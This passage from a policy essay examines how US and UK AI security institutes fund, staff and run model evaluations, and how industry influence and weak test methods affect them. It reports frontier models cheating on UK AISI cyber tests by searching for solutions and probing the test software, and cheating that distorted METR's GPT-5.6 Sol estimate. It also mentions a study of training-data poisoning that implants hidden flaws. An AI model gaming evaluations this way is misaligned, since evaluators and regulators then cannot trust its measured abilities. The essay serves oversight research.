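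The White House had asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal year 2027. The Institute for Progress considers $26 million enough for basic evaluations and standards, and $84 million enough for everything the administration has asked the center to do. Less than half of the $84 million would go directly to building and running evaluations and monitoring the field, and much of the rest would go to standards, international work, computing and support staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a more ambitious center with its own high-security computing, which would cost $67–155 million a year plus $155–275 million to set up.

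These figures are all little better than informed guesses. Obernolte withdrew an amendment that would have authorized $100 million a year, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he conceded nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. Transformer reports that a procedural rule kept the bill from going above $20 million.

Pay limits probably explain less of the gap than one might expect. The ordinary federal pay scale in Washington tops out at about $195,200, according to the Institute for Progress, which thinks senior researchers would need more under special hiring rules. The UK AI Security Institute's highest advertised salary is £145,000, or about $195,000 at October's exchange rate. Nearly half of that is a "technical allowance" on top of base pay, according to its *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous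 Systems* (2026).

So the British government has to make a special exception to pay its experts about what the American government can pay under its normal rules. British salaries are generally lower, which makes £145,000 more attractive in London than the same sum in Washington. Still, the British institute has recruited well while paying far less than the leading AI companies.

Money wouldn't solve all of CAISI's problems, either. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The center also seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the government restricted them, and the tests seem to have had little effect on the decision. Whittlestone and Clark had warned of a measurement body that "doesn't quite connect to the right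 parts of government".

The British institute has closer connections. In July, a minister said it would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported.

### Two regulators that lacked expertise

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. In 2007 a group of outside experts told the agency's Science Board, its panel of scientific advisers, that the FDA's science was not good enough for its job. Their report, *FDA Science and Mission at Risk*, found that the agency's scientific base had eroded, that it had too few scientists with the right skills, and that its computer systems were inadequate. The FDA had trouble recruiting and keeping scientists and did too little to keep their training current. The group concluded that the agency therefore could not properly regulate products based on newer science,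 such as genomics and nanotechnology.

This is close to what supporters of AI research mandates fear. The group attributed the decline to funding that hadn't kept up with the FDA's growing responsibilities and scientific change. Its finding was an expert judgement about capacity and didn't count bad decisions. The chair, Gail Cassell, was also a vice president of the drug company Eli Lilly, and drug companies have an interest in an FDA with enough staff to review their products quickly. More importantly, the FDA fell behind even though it already had laboratories and research programmes, so a legal power to do research doesn't protect a regulator whose budget doesn't keep up.

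The problem was narrower at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the car-safety regulator, which had few specialists in electronics or software. In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled millions of cars after reports that some had accelerated without the driver intending it. The agency had identified two mechanical causes, pedals that stuck and floor mats that trapped them, but many people also suspected a fault in the electronics that controlled the throttle. In March 2010, the government asked NASA engineers to investigate.

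NASA's engineers examined the circuits and software, and in February 2011 they reported that they had found no electronic fault capable of causing the dangerous accelerations. They added that this did not prove that no such fault existed.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the affair in *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (2012). Their committee thought the agency had been justified in closing its investigation, but was troubled that the agency had needed so much help from NASA to answer questions about electronics convincingly.

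The regulator had probably been right about the pedals and floor mats, but it could not show that it was right about the electronics, so the public had little reason to believe it. Like the FDA, it was already doing its own research, but its crash tests could not help answer a question about software.

### Can a regulator buy or borrow expertise?

The Toyota inquiry also shows that borrowing specialists can work. A regulator that needs them only occasionally may do better to call on another agency than to employ them permanently. The National Academies committee thought it unrealistic for the car-safety agency to keep experts in every relevant field on staff, and recommended a standing panel of outside advisers instead.

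CAISI already borrows some of its expertise. ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* describes its plans to bring in experts as guest researchers and through non-profit organizations, alongside ordinary hiring. The Institute for Progress expects other departments to help develop tests involving biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It also proposes that the center spend the equivalent of a tenth of its staff and overhead costs on contracts and grants.

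Borrowing experts has two drawbacks, both visible in the Toyota case. The first is delay. NASA took about ten months, longer than the eight months in which ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly impossible for AI to completely solved. The second is that the experts leave when the inquiry ends, even though questions may remain. In a 2013 Oklahoma trial over a fatal crash, Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, testified that Toyota's throttle software had defects that could cause unintended acceleration. The jury found against Toyota, but a verdict does not settle an engineering question. A regulator with its own software engineers could have examined Barr's new analysis and told the public what it thought.

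The standard objection to buying expertise from contractors, instead of doing research in-house, is that a regulator must know enough to judge what it is buying. An official who can't tell a good evaluation from a poor one is likely to choose the cheaper contractor, or the more confident one. The same problem arises if the regulator licenses private assessors and lets the companies pay them, because it has to decide which assessors are competent.

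Some evidence for this reply comes from business. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that companies that do their own research become better at recognizing and using other people's discoveries. They studied manufacturers, which can lose business to competitors if they miss a discovery. A regulator has no competitors, so it may take longer to notice its mistake.

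Facial recognition is an example from government. In 2018 two outside researchers, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial systems worked less well for some combinations of gender and skin type. In December 2019 NIST published tests of more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that their performance differed significantly between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark point out that Buolamwini and Gebru had built on a dataset and methods that NIST developed earlier.

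Outsiders drew attention to the problem before government tests did, which counts against the claim that a public body must do its own research to know when something is wrong. But NIST could check the problem across the industry within about two years because it already had a testing programme running. A body that first had to hire people or write a contract would probably have taken longer.

The reply is fairly convincing, but it supports less than a broad research mandate. It shows that a regulator needs enough experts to ask good questions, check the answers and notice when an outsider has found something important. Confirmatory research would keep those skills in use. None of these cases shows that the same regulator must also do open-ended science, such as searching for mathematical guarantees about alignment.

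The best argument for going further may be recruitment. Someone who could work at a leading AI company may not want to spend years reading other people's test reports. The AI Security Institute advertises "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure" and the chance to publish, but the companies can easily beat its salary. A regulator that offered only inspection work would have to compete mainly on pay. Research could help it hire people who would otherwise stay at the companies, although many of the best candidates would still come from the firms it regulates.

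## How can a regulator become dependent on the companies it oversees?

A regulator can become dependent on an industry by hiring its former staff, testing models that the companies provide, and using methods that the companies helped to write. This can happen without bribes, threats or even much lobbying. Each choice can be sensible on its own, but together they can leave the regulator unable to reach or defend a conclusion that the companies dislike.

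### From bought favours to borrowed knowledge

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. His examples included state limits on truck weights and occupational licensing. Licensing keeps newcomers out of a trade, so the people already in it can charge more, and they reward the politicians responsible with votes and money.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that Stigler's followers often diagnosed capture on weak evidence. A rule that suits an industry may also result from a mistake, political gridlock or an honest view of the public interest. They define capture as regulation repeatedly moving away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture therefore has to say what the public interest required, show that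 policy moved away from it, and show that the industry deliberately did enough to cause a good part of the shift. Carpenter and Moss doubt that even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines out of the American market for decades, fully meets this standard.

They also think capture comes in degrees. It is strong if the public would be better off without the regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency. It is weak if industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. They suspect most real cases are weak. Capture can also mean too little regulation, through unused powers or feeble enforcement, which they call corrosive capture. Critics of AI research mandates mostly have this kind in mind. Stigler's kind is also possible, since a large developer might welcome costly tests that a smaller rival could not afford.

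A regulator's dependence on a company is easier to show than regulatory capture, because a regulator can depend on a company that does not want to mislead it. Several later writers have tried to explain how this dependence develops.

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner blamed the volume of information that regulators receive. American agencies have to consider everything that outsiders submit about a proposed rule, and Wagner argued that neither Congress nor the courts had given anyone a reason to be brief. Participants therefore submit too much, and eventually only well-informed insiders can follow the decision, most of whom the industry pays to do so.

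In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for information capture in AI policy. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies, and extracted the evidence each comment cited. Businesses did not supply more technical information than other commenters. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence overall, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture.

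Their method could have missed some of what worried Wagner, because they removed reports that commenters had attached, and attachments are an obvious way to overwhelm an agency with documents. More importantly, a body that tests AI models gets much of its information in private, from meetings, technical documents and the models themselves, none of which appears in a public file of comments.

The legal scholar James Kwak argued in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) that regulators more readily accept the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. He describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff preparing a new consumer protection agency. A bank executive mistook someone in the room for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and explained that they worked for the bank's existing regulator.

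Experiments show that group membership and status affect trust, even when experimenters assign them at random. Showing that they changed a particular regulation is much harder. Kwak acknowledges that a person's beliefs always have several possible causes, and in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) fully concedes that proof is difficult.

### McCarty's model of a complex industry

In Kwak's account, regulators are open to influence because they have ordinary human weaknesses. The political scientist Nolan McCarty showed that a perfectly rational regulator could end up in much the same position. He published one version of this argument in Carpenter and Moss's book and a later one as *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017).

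1. A legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm.
2. The firm knows what different policies would lead to, and the agency does not.
3. The firm decides how much to invest in regulating itself. The agency can learn about the field only by watching these efforts.
4. The agency regulates with whatever knowledge it has gained. The more complex the field, the closer the outcome comes to what the firm wanted.
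5. If the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm invests less in regulating itself, because it fears that the agency will use the results against it.

An example, with numbers that are not McCarty's, shows why complexity helps the company. Suppose the outcomes of a safety rule lie on a scale where the regulator wants 0 and the company wants a laxer outcome, at 4. The company knows exactly what any rule will lead to. If the regulator writes its own rule, the outcome will average 0 but vary with a standard deviation of *s*. Suppose also that the regulator's loss is the square of the outcome's distance from 0. Its average loss is then *s*² under its own rule and *b*² under a company practice that reliably leads to an outcome of *b*. So the regulator does better to accept the company's practice whenever *b* is smaller than *s*.

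In a simple field, where *s* is 1, the company can move the outcome only to about 1. In a harder field, where *s* is 3, it can move the outcome to nearly 3. When *s* is above 4, the regulator does best to give the company everything it wants. In each case the regulator makes the right choice given what it knows, and nobody lies or takes a bribe.

Research would reduce the regulator's uncertainty, which is a good argument for a research mandate. But the research helps less if the company controls what the regulator can study. A company that chooses the model version, the documents and the length of the test can influence how much uncertainty remains and in which direction the regulator errs.

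In McCarty's 2014 version, the firm earns "expertise rents", his term for the benefits it receives because it knows more. The legislature may then prefer an agency that sympathizes with the firm. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, objects that these results depend on two doubtful assumptions: that an agency can learn the true effects of regulation if it spends enough, and that firms fully understand the harm they do to society.

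Both are especially doubtful for frontier AI. Developers cannot fully explain why their models behave as they do, and a new model's abilities sometimes surprise them. They therefore have less private knowledge to exploit than McCarty's firm. But a regulator that relies on them may copy their honest mistakes, which could be worse than a known bias towards their interests.

### What studies of AI policy have found

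*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists the features that make AI prone to capture: fast innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. These features are a reason to expect capture, and a few researchers have looked for evidence of it.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about industry influence in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers work on, and 13 mentioned advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, nine information management, and seven cultural capture through status. The experts worried mostly that there would be no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals at the expense of others.

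*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, draws on news coverage of large international AI events. It identifies 27 patterns of corporate capture, with techniques similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*.

These studies help identify where to look, but neither meets Carpenter and Moss's standard. Interviews record what experts have noticed or fear, and news articles tend to focus on conflict and big names. These methods also cannot show what a policy would have been without the companies' efforts. Both studies deal with AI policy in general, whereas a public body that does research is exposed to influence in some more specific ways.

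### Access to models

A public body that wants to test a model before its release needs a copy of the model or access to one. Under a voluntary agreement, the company decides which version to provide, how long the testers have, and how much they can see of the model's internal workings. Officials who expect to need access to the next model in a few months have a reason to stay on good terms with its developer.

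Short testing windows are well documented. The American and British institutes published their joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, but called the findings preliminary and said they had limited time and resources. Developers have also limited what private evaluators could learn about a model and demanded results very quickly, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

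A short testing window tends to make a model look less capable, and so safer, than it is, because testers will find fewer ways to draw out its abilities in one week than in eight. The company benefits from this error even if it set the schedule for purely commercial reasons.

Control over publication can matter as much as control over the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text because METR had received sensitive information. METR said its other published reports were not subject to this requirement. The disclosure doesn't show that OpenAI removed anything. But if a report published on such terms contains no criticism, readers can't tell whether the testers found no problem, the company objected, or the testers left out something they expected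 the company to object to.

It is hard to tell whether the same thing would happen to a government body, because the terms of CAISI's agreements are hard to study. In May 2026 Chris Fall, who led the center at the time, called independent and rigorous measurement science essential, according to Expansión. Transformer reported that the Department of Commerce removed a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that same month, without explanation. It also reported that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June. In this case the government kept the findings from the public, and there is no evidence that a company asked it to.

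In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" independent evaluators in their companies, with privileges like those of employees. This should give evaluators more time and a better view of how a model was made. Kalkar and colleagues worry that it will also make evaluation on the company's terms seem normal, and they report that disputes over publishing the findings have already begun. Kwak would probably worry that an evaluator who spends every day with a company's staff may come to see the company's problems as they do.

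Companies have legitimate reasons to set conditions. A test report can reveal trade secrets or show readers how to bypass a safeguard, and a company that lends an unreleased model takes a security risk. A right to check a report for such details is much easier to defend than a right to approve its conclusions. Agreements could grant the first right without the second, but outsiders can't check whether they do while the texts remain private.

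### People who move between companies and government

Few people can test frontier models well, and many of them have worked at the companies that build them. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, previously led work on aligning models at OpenAI. Two of UK AISI's most senior technical staff, Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving, also used to work at OpenAI. People also leave government for these companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025.

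Officials may go easy on a company that might hire them later, but Kwak worries that they could do so even without the prospect of a job. He counts 148 former employees of financial regulators who registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010. When so many people make the move, regulators and the industry's representatives are, in effect, the same people at different points in their careers, and they may trust one another's judgement without ever discussing a job.

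Joint research creates a similar tie. In October 2025, UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data. They found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to give models of very different sizes a hidden flaw. A government scientist could hardly have done this work as well without a developer's help. A scientist who wants that help again may hesitate when the institute next has to criticize one of the developer's models.

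But the poisoning study is also evidence against the worry. Anthropic published it even though the result was bad news for every company that trains models on text from the internet, including Anthropic itself.

More generally, an expert who moves from a company to a regulator brings knowledge that the regulator would otherwise have to request from the company. In the example with the safety rule, hiring that person reduces *s* permanently, though they may remain sympathetic to their former employer. A regulator that refused to hire anyone from the industry might avoid such sympathies but still depend on the companies for every technical explanation.

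Regulators' sense of identity can also set them against the industry. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which attracts people who want to protect the environment and expect to oppose polluters. Many people who join an AI safety institute probably see themselves similarly. They have usually given up a lot of money to join, and some left their companies over disagreements about safety.

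The career moves described here show an opportunity for influence, but none of them shows that an official favoured a company. One way to test for favouritism would be to compare how officials with and without ties to a company judged the same evidence about its models, but neither institute publishes the records needed to do this.

### Fees, deadlines and research grants

Companies can fund a public body through fees, like those in the Great American AI Act draft. Fees spare taxpayers the cost and give the agency a steadier income than annual appropriations. They also give companies a reason to ask what they get for their money, which is usually faster work from the agency.

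The best evidence comes from the FDA, the American drug regulator. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their products, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. The law backed the deadlines with a threat of funding cuts, according to Psychiatric Times. The agency at first had 12 months to review most new drugs, and later ten, with six for urgently needed ones. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

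Critics said at the time that the fees would make the agency too dependent on the industry. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, co-editor of the book on capture, published a study of the deadlines with Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they looked at when the agency had approved new drugs that it reviewed between 1950 and 2004.

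After the law passed, approvals bunched up in the two months before the deadline. Drugs approved in those months had more safety problems later. The odds that a company would withdraw such a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high as for drugs approved at other times, and the odds of a later "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 4.4 times as high. The estimates were very imprecise because few drugs are ever withdrawn, and the 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. Psychiatric Times gave a lower figure, putting the increase in recalls at two to three times.

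The FDA disputed the study immediately. According to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*, the agency's own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before the deadline, but too few for the difference to be statistically significant. Janet Woodcock, the head of its drug centre, said, "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready," and pointed out that the agency could always refuse approval. Carpenter's team rechecked their statistics and stood by them. A follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that these approvals were linked with more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts.

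The study's findings are about deadlines, and the same law introduced both deadlines and fees, so they can't show that company money by itself made reviewers more lenient. Reviewers might have rushed just as much if Congress had set the same deadlines and paid for the reviews entirely. Patients also wanted new drugs sooner, and some lived longer because they got them. The study supports the narrower but still useful conclusion that when an industry pays for faster decisions, the speed may affect their quality even if nobody tries to influence a particular decision.

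Some AI proposals include deadlines that would put more pressure on the regulator than the FDA's did. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring CAISI to evaluate frontier models before their release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI could not block a model under this plan, and that the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. When the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market. Under OpenAI's plan, an understaffed CAISI would miss deadlines and developers could release models without a finished evaluation, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's budget.

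Fees do more damage when companies can choose their regulator. According to Kwak, the US Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, seemed to attract fee-paying "customers" with the promise of lax regulation. Private AI evaluators would have to compete in this way if developers could choose and pay them, but a single AI regulator with compulsory fees would not.

Money can also reach a public body through joint research funding. UK AISI's own budget comes from taxpayers, but the institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund that pays outside researchers to work on alignment. The British government launched the fund in July 2025 with £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million. The first backers included Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which offered up to £5 million in cloud computing.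 OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million (about a fifth) from OpenAI, and had awarded its first 60 grants.

UK AISI runs the selection and takes advice from outside experts. OpenAI said its contribution would not influence the choice of projects and would fund more of those reviewers had already vetted. This is a sensible safeguard, because a donor that arrives after the vetting has fewer chances to affect it. But the advisers announced at the launch included Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who also sits on OpenAI's board. There is no public sign that Kolter or any company favoured or blocked a project.

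The money also goes to outside researchers, so the institute would not have to lay off testers if OpenAI stopped paying. The effect on the wider field could matter more, because alignment researchers who need grants have a reason not to offend the donors, and a government that wants a second opinion on a company's safety claims will often ask the same researchers. But if the companies gave nothing, there would be less alignment research to consult.

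### Methods developed with the companies

A regulator that judges a company by the company's own methods may not notice what those methods leave out. In 2004, for example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks use their internal models to calculate how much capital they needed to absorb losses, which allowed them to borrow more. In exchange, the commission gained new powers to supervise the banks, but according to Kwak it hardly used them. Some of these banks failed or had to be rescued in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

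Nobody can say exactly how much the rule contributed to the crisis. Officials had a plausible reason for it, which was that the banks knew their own risks best. The usual reason for letting AI companies help write the tests is likewise that they know their own risks best.

Under OpenAI's June 2026 plan, CAISI would work with AI developers to create ways of measuring some of the most serious risks. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Researchers have no agreed way to measure it, so the first widely accepted method could determine what counts as a dangerous amount. The companies would have helped design that method before anyone knew which of them would exceed the limit.

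Khan doesn't think joint development is inevitable. OpenAI itself stresses that the government has things no company can match, such as classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear weapons. The government lacks access to the models, the latest methods and enough skilled people, but Khan argues that it could acquire all of these. Working with the developers would save time.

Khan is also wary of a body that keeps revising its own standards, because the most technically capable company will always be there to influence the next version. Khan proposes public consultation and a written reason for each change to a binding rule. The findings of Tran and colleagues strengthen the case for consultation. If universities and civil society groups cite more research than businesses do, an open consultation could bring in evidence that a private working group with developers would miss.

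So far, the evidence in AI mostly shows opportunities for companies to influence regulators, rather than actual influence. OpenAI's plan is only a proposal, and eight days later Anthropic published a very different one, which would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. The two companies evidently disagree about what powers a regulator should have. Government bodies also influence the companies, as the companies' citations of UK AISI's AgentHarm show.

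Excluding the companies would also cause problems. Their engineers know which prompts, tools and settings get the best performance from a model, and a test designed without their help could badly underestimate what the model can do. A company can explain how its model works without having a say in what score should count as dangerous. In practice, it may be hard for a regulator to accept the technical advice without also giving the company influence over that threshold, because company staff who explain why a test is unfair are often right.

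### Would companies tell a regulator less?

There is a serious case for keeping research in a body that cannot punish anyone, because companies may tell it more. Suppose a company's staff suspect, but are not sure, that a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. They can ask an institute's scientists for help without much risk. Before telling a regulator that could fine the company or withdraw the model, they would probably have to consult the company's lawyers, who would advise them to say as little as the law allowed.

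This is close to the last step of McCarty's 2017 model, in which the firm invests less in its own safety work because it fears that the agency will use the results against it. On this view, a regulator with a research mandate could end up with stronger powers but worse information than an institute. Reiss (2012) argues more broadly in *The Benefits of Capture* that calling every close relationship between a regulator and an industry "capture" condemns it in advance and overlooks what the public may gain from it.

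UK AISI's record, including its work with OpenAI on GPT-5, supports this view. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given the British and American institutes versions of its systems with different levels of protection, including none, along with internal documents about known weaknesses and live scores from its filters. Many regulators with legal powers would welcome that much access.

But voluntary access has also failed. Leading companies agreed to government testing at a summit in England. Nearly six months later, in April 2024, *Politico* reported that most of them had still not let the British institute, which could only request access, test their models before release.

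Companies' reasons for cooperating are also hard to know. Some probably share information because they fear that governments will otherwise pass stricter laws. If so, the institute owes part of its access to powers that somebody else might get. Companies may also value the reassurance that government testing gives the public. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss warn against treating this letter as proof of capture, because it shows only what one interested observer expected. It does show that an industry can have reasons to welcome a weak overseer.

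A good test would compare what the same company tells a body that can punish it with what it tells one that can't. The EU AI Office has had the power to punish companies since August 2026, so this may soon be possible, but the companies' answers to its first formal requests are not public. For now, the argument for voluntary sharing is much more convincing for problems that a company wants to solve anyway, such as a hole in a safeguard, than for findings that would delay a profitable release.

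## How far can a regulator rely on evaluation methods, including its own?

A regulator with full access to a model still has to decide what to test, how hard to try and what result counts as dangerous. Competent testers can make these decisions differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### From a simulated break-in to a legal threshold

UK AISI has published unusually detailed results for a cyberattack test called The Last Ones. An AI agent has to break into a simulated company network and steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The agent has to explore the network, steal passwords, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar software operates.

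The designers had to decide which real danger the simulation should represent. According to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), the institute maps the routes by which an ability could lead to harm. Testing the harm itself would often be dangerous, so the institute looks for substitute tasks and asks specialists whether they are realistic.

A test environment is usually simpler than the real system it stands in for. The AI Security Institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a test in which a model attacks a simulated network. But Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* pointed out that nobody defends the network and that the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. A model that completes the test has therefore shown that it can break into a neglected network.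 How much harm that could do depends on how many hospitals and companies have such networks, which nobody can learn by testing the model.

The testers also choose how much computing power the agent may use, usually by setting a limit in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. A regulator that stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete it.

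The institute found the same effect in its shorter hacking tasks. It estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with 80% reliability. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. UK AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, so the larger limit made as much difference as 13 months of AI progress at that rate.

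There is no correct limit on how much an evaluator should spend on a test attack. A teenager might spend fifty dollars on a real one and a hostile government fifty million, and as prices fall, a criminal gang may in a few years be able to afford what only a government can today. Evaluators face the same kind of choice with other test settings. For one cyber evaluation in July 2026, the AI Security Institute gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, a combination not available to the general public.

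A regulator can also miss a capability by making too few attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, a regulator that makes only five attempts has about a 17% chance of seeing no successes. Ten attempts reduce that chance to about 3%, but they still leave the success rate uncertain. After 3 successes in 10, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

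Scoring can be difficult, even though the agent either gets the data or doesn't. A regulator could give credit for milestones, but a model that got stuck at the eighth would then look almost as dangerous as one that finished. An agent may also reach the goal by a route that shouldn't count. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined the institute's cyber tests for actions that broke the rules of the task. Every model checked had tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the software that ran the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

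UK AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying intent to deceive. Its staff read transcripts before publishing results, and they believe no successful cheating has inflated the published scores. But the automated monitor that counted cheating attempts can miss some, so the true rates may be higher.

Cheating did more damage to METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated the length of software task that the model would complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. A legal threshold of 40 hours would exempt the model under the first scoring rule and cover it under the other two.

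METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Because its own test had failed, it had to rely more on OpenAI. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

No law uses The Last Ones as a threshold. The EU AI Act relies first on the amount of computation used in training, and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if that amount exceeds 10²⁵ calculations. The amount used to train a model is fairly easy to check, but it stays the same when a user gives the finished model 20 times as much computing power to work with.

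An American executive order comes closer to a threshold for dangerous abilities. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, directed several agencies in June to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides whether a model has reached that level. Developers of covered models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it as the basis for a licensing system.

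The classified tests may look nothing like The Last Ones. If they were similar, the NSA could set the threshold at one success in ten attempts, which would cover Mythos Preview, or at more than five, which would not. The right choice depends on how much risk the government will accept, what defences exist and the consequences of a delay, none of which the test results can settle. Companies face the same difficulty with their own safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body, acknowledges that setting cyber thresholds and testing models against them can be challenging.

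Outsiders have little chance to examine the government's choice. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had finalized its testing framework in August but had not published it. As Hickok (2026) accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, there are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret, since an adversary could study them to learn which attacks the government can detect. The government could still publish the threshold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export controls have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with classified methods of assessment. A public threshold would let people argue about the value judgement, even if they couldn't check the measurement.

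### How good are the tests?

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A maths exam written in difficult English, for example, may have poor construct validity because it partly measures reading. The largest review of construct validity for language models is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which examined benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks used to compare models.

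The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened them down to 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, the experts recorded how its makers had defined what they were measuring, chosen the tasks, scored the answers and supported their claims.

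About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested or unclear. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem because they test for qualities such as "harmlessness", which people define differently. Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 43% took at least some of their material from earlier benchmarks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Just over half offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers claimed.

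Reusing questions from an existing test can carry its flaws into the new one. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that borrows its questions cannot test how well a model handles larger numbers.

The review covers academic benchmarks, and government tests of dangerous abilities may be better. The Last Ones, for example, is more realistic than a set of multiple-choice questions. The reviewers' judgements were also somewhat uncertain. When a second reviewer independently assessed 46 of the papers, the average agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Even experts with a shared checklist can disagree about whether a test is any good, which matters for laws that would require an official to certify that a method is adequate.

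Government institutes have begun to agree on good practice. Their international network, which includes nine countries and the EU, published its first guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators define what they want to measure before they choose a test, look at individual questions, and check automatic scores against human ones. It covers only tests that software can score, mostly tests of what models can do. It leaves out tests of agents (which would include The Last Ones), uplift studies, attacks on safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results.

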